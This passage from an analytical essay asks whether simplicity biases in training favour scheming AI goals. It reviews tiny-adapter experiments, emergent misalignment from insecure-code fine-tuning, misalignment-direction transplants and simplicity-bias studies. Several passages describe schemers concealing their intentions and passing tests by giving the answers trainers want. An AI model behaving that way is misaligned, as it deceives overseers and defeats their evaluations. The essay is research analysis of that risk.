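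No goal can have a negative length, so a schemer's goal can be shorter than the intended goal by at most the intended goal's length. If the intended goal adds 200 bits to a model that already understands it, no other goal can be more than 200 bits shorter. An experiment that showed how few bits it takes to install an intended goal would therefore put an upper bound on the schemer's advantage.

A preference for short networks would also apply to the sum of the two terms on the right, so any extra code for a schemer's reasoning would reduce the advantage of its shorter goal.

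### Large changes in behaviour from small updates

Experiments that change a trained model with very few numbers come closest to measuring the last term. Developers often adapt a model by freezing its weights and training a small addition called an adapter. In LoRA, the most common method, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to each of the model's weight matrices. The width of the thin matrices is the adapter's rank. Even a rank-1 adapter for a Llama model with 8 billion weights contains about 3 million trained numbers.

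Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a much smaller adapter, TinyLoRA. It changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v<sub>1</sub>P<sub>1</sub> + … + v<sub>u</sub>P<sub>u</sub>)V<sup>T</sup>

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and describe its strongest directions. Morris and colleagues usually kept two of these directions. Each P is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>u</sub>, which all the weight matrices can share. If they do and u = 1, training changes the entire model by adjusting a single number.

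They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, a collection of mathematics word problems. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits), raised accuracy from 76 to 91 percent. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95 percent, and training a single number raised it by about 4 points.

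The model's accuracy before training matters a great deal here. In a second set of experiments, with different training problems and settings, the same model already scored 88.2 percent on GSM8K before training and 91.8 percent after training 13 numbers. The gain was larger on harder problems. Across six sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent when 13 numbers were trained and to 55.2 percent when all the weights were trained, so training 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the full improvement.

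Such small updates worked much less well when the model learned by imitating written solutions, with accuracy on GSM8K reaching only 83 percent with 13 numbers and 84 percent with 120. Morris and colleagues explain the difference by what the model has to learn under each method. A written solution contains many details that have nothing to do with being correct, and imitation trains the model to reproduce all of them. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit. In the GSM8K runs, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three rounds, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits. At this stage, a difference of 1,000 bits between two goals is no longer negligible compared with the information in the training signal.

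With so few numbers to choose, gradient descent is unnecessary. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, searched for good values directly. Their program tries some values, measures what share of a random batch of problems the language model solves, fits a statistical model to the results and uses it to pick the next values. In experiments on ten language models from four families, this matched or exceeded the gains from reinforcement learning with up to four trained numbers. When models with 7 to 8 billion weights were scored on the answers they give by always choosing the most likely next token, the search overtook reinforcement learning's final accuracy after about 2,000 graded answers on average, compared with the 101,000 that reinforcement learning used. Marking an answer right or wrong gives at most one bit of feedback, so no more than about 2,000 bits were enough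 to find the improvement.

The updates of Zhu and colleagues are longer but cover more subjects. Each student has 3,984 trained numbers, 16 at each of 249 places in the model, and each number takes one of five levels, so the numbers can take up to about 9,250 bits. The compressed image classifiers nearly filled the space available to them, but the updates for programming and general knowledge took less than 40 percent of this maximum. More than 80 percent of the numbers in these updates fell on a single level near zero. This is modest evidence that training leaves much of an adapter unused when a task does not require it, although training lasted only 200 steps.

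### What small updates show about the cost of a goal

These experiments put an upper limit on how many bits it takes to change a model's behaviour in a useful way, given what the model already contains. They make it plausible that changing a goal could take just as few bits. If a few hundred bits can make a model much better at mathematics, a network's goal need not have a long description just because the network is large.

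But getting better at mathematics problems is not learning a new goal. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could already solve many of the problems, and its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Other details fit this explanation. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform as well, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems before. The size of the update needed therefore depends on what the model learned in earlier training, and the results so far come mainly from mathematics.

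Suppose that a 208-bit update could give a model the intended goal. A schemer's goal could then be at most 208 bits shorter. That difference would be too small to notice in a compression bound, but under a true Occam prior it could still change the odds by a factor of up to about 10<sup>62</sup>. An intended goal that takes so few bits to specify would therefore weaken the argument for scheming considerably only if the preference for short descriptions were weaker than that prior.

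Small updates can also produce unwanted behaviour. If helpful behaviour needs only a small update because the model already contains most of what is required, the same applies to harmful behaviour the model has learned about.

### Adapters that cause broad misalignment

Research on "emergent misalignment" is more directly relevant. Betley and coauthors found that a language model they trained to write code with hidden security flaws also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Turner and coauthors (2025) produced the same effect with other training data, such as harmful medical advice.

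Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared adapters of different rank with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code, then collected 800 answers from each resulting model to eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Another language model judged the answers. The table gives the share of all answers that were coherent and misaligned, and the share that contained insecure code.

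| What training could change | Misaligned answers (%) | Insecure code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Rank-8 adapter | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Rank-32 adapter | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Rank-64 adapter | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| All weights (average of four runs) | 0.3 | – |

The most restricted training produced the most widespread misbehaviour. Drake and Eberstadt propose that the adapter's capacity explains this. Before this training, the model already contains an internal pattern associated with a misaligned character, and someone with that character might well write insecure code. A small adapter has little capacity to learn the narrow skill separately, so it activates the existing pattern. A larger adapter can learn a solution that affects only code.

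If this is right, limiting the size of an update can lead a model to learn a broad disposition instead of a narrow skill, because the disposition requires a smaller update. That would support one part of the argument from short goals, the claim that a model may acquire a trait its trainers did not ask for because it already has most of the mechanisms the trait requires.

However, the results for each rank come from a single training run, and the pattern did not appear in Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion weights. The rank-64 adapters also fitted the training data better than the rank-1 adapters, so the comparison does not hold fit constant. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the trend to rank and learning rate together, since both affect how far an adapter trains. The type of training data mattered too. Full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-weight model on harmful medical advice produced about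 22 percent misaligned answers, so broad misalignment does not require a small update.

A low-rank adapter also does not necessarily have a short description. A rank-1 adapter for a model of this size has millions of trained numbers, while TinyLoRA can use just one. The misaligned models gave openly harmful answers, whereas a schemer would hide its intentions. The experiments concern how compactly a disposition to behave badly can be encoded, not how compactly a long-term goal that gives a model a reason to behave well in training can be.

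### Whether the goal is a separate part

The rule for adding description lengths works for any division into two parts that one can define, even if the network does not store its goal in one place. But training can shorten the goal and leave everything else alone only if it can change the goal separately. Belrose and Pope doubt that it can, and Carlsmith thinks it less likely if a model's pursuit of goals is "messy" rather than "clean". Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect that the algorithms in neural networks will often resemble collections of partial programs and rules of thumb.

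Drake and Eberstadt's experiments give some evidence on both sides. They identified the misaligned character with a direction in the network's internal activity, the average difference between its activity on misaligned and aligned answers. When they added this direction to a second model that shared only its original pretraining with the first, 2.8 percent of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. When they removed the direction from a model trained on harmful advice, misaligned answers fell from 21 to 10 percent. So part of the disposition behaves like a component that one can transfer or remove.

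But about half of the misaligned answers remained. The researchers used a different method to compute a second direction, which overlapped only modestly with the original and also caused misalignment. In another experiment, they pushed the models away from the original direction while training them on harmful medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28 percent in the larger model and from about 24 to 50 percent in the 7-billion-weight model. Pushing in random directions did not have this effect.

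These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a single component contains the disposition. If training can produce the same behaviour in several ways, the behaviour's description length is not the length of any one component, and blocking the simplest way may just lead training to another. A long-term goal might be more unified than a tendency to give bad advice, but no comparable experiment has isolated such a goal and measured its description length.

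### Which of two solutions a learner adopts

One could avoid the question of where a goal is stored by giving a network two possible solutions and observing which it adopts. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe the theoretical version of this choice with singular learning theory, which measures a solution's complexity by its local learning coefficient λ. Take a complex solution that does what the trainers intended and a simpler one that does not. For a Bayesian learner with n training examples, and leaving out smaller terms,

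ln(odds of the simple solution) ≈ (λ<sub>complex</sub> − λ<sub>simple</sub>) × ln n − (extra loss of the simple solution) × n

Suppose the coefficients differ by 10 and the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.001 nats per example. The learner favours the simple solution up to about 117,000 examples. Beyond that it favours the more complex one, because the loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with log n.

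The case that resembles scheming is the one where the simple solution has no extra loss. The second term is then zero, so the learner never switches, and more data of the same kind only strengthens its preference. With 117,000 examples, a difference of 10 in the coefficients would favour the simple solution by a factor of about 10<sup>50</sup>. But as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge, gradient descent does not necessarily find the solutions that a Bayesian learner considers most probable. The coefficient is also not a measure of program length, and nobody has measured it for a schemer.

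Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested a similar prediction on real networks in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They trained small image classifiers to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. They coloured the digits so that colour was also a clue to the correct answer, but reversed the relationship between colour and answer in some images. In some experiments, a pattern in the last column of pixels showed whether the relationship was reversed in that image.

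The theory behind the test assumes that a network adopts whichever feature gives the lowest total cost:

total cost = bits to describe the model + N × average bits to encode one label

N is the number of training images. In the main colour experiment, colour gave the right answer for 75 percent of the images, and the digit's shape gave it for all of them. Predicting from colour leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, and predicting perfectly from shape leaves none. If a model of the shapes took 1,000 bits more than a model of the colours, the theory would predict a switch from colour to shape at about N = 1,000 / 0.81, or 1,230 images.

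A second experiment reversed the roles. The researchers changed 15 percent of the labels, so a network using only the digit's shape could get at most 85 percent right. The colour and the pixel pattern together always gave the right answer, but a network had to memorize 100 patterns to use them. Here the theory predicts that the network will rely on the digit's shape when it has a moderate amount of data, and switch to the patterns once there is enough data to justify learning them.

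To find out which feature a network used, Marty and colleagues tested it on images in which only one feature was related to the label. They also shuffled one feature at a time and measured how far accuracy fell. The networks changed features in the predicted order, but gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. When the researchers varied the reliability of the features and the number of patterns, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks abandoned colour sooner when it was less reliable, and they switched to the patterns later when there were more of them.

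This is good evidence that small networks trade accuracy against some kind of simplicity. It is weaker evidence that they prefer short programs, because Marty and colleagues, like Finzi and colleagues, measured a model's length by adding up the excess loss before learning was complete. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples, so parity would count as complex despite its short program. The result comes close to showing that networks adopt features that are easy to learn and predict well, trading one against the other.

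### How far the result carries over to goals

The features in these experiments did not fit the data equally well. A switching point exists only if one feature predicts better than another, so the correlation of 0.976 is not direct evidence about ties. The theory does imply that when two features predict exactly equally well, the network favours the simpler one, however much data it sees. If that held for goals, and if a schemer's goal were easier to learn than the intended one, more training of the same kind would not remove the schemer's goal.

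A schemer's goal could be shorter than the intended one without being easier to learn. Marty and colleagues note that pretraining can make a complicated feature easy to learn, because the network has already learned much of what the feature requires. Training could likewise make the intended goal easier to learn than a shorter one that never comes up in training. But it would also make it easier to learn goals that are close to the intended one but slightly wrong, like that of the agent that learned to go right instead of fetching the coin.

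The classifiers were also much simpler than any system that could scheme. Each had two hidden layers of 256 units and gave a single answer to each image, without planning or acting over time. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only features a network uses separately, while real tasks often reward combining several partly reliable ones. A network that pursues several goals to different degrees would raise the same difficulty.

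Finally, the researchers could find out which feature a classifier used by making colour and shape disagree, because a classifier that relies on colour will then answer according to colour. This method could fail for the goals that matter most, because a schemer that recognized such a test would have a reason to give the answer its trainers wanted.
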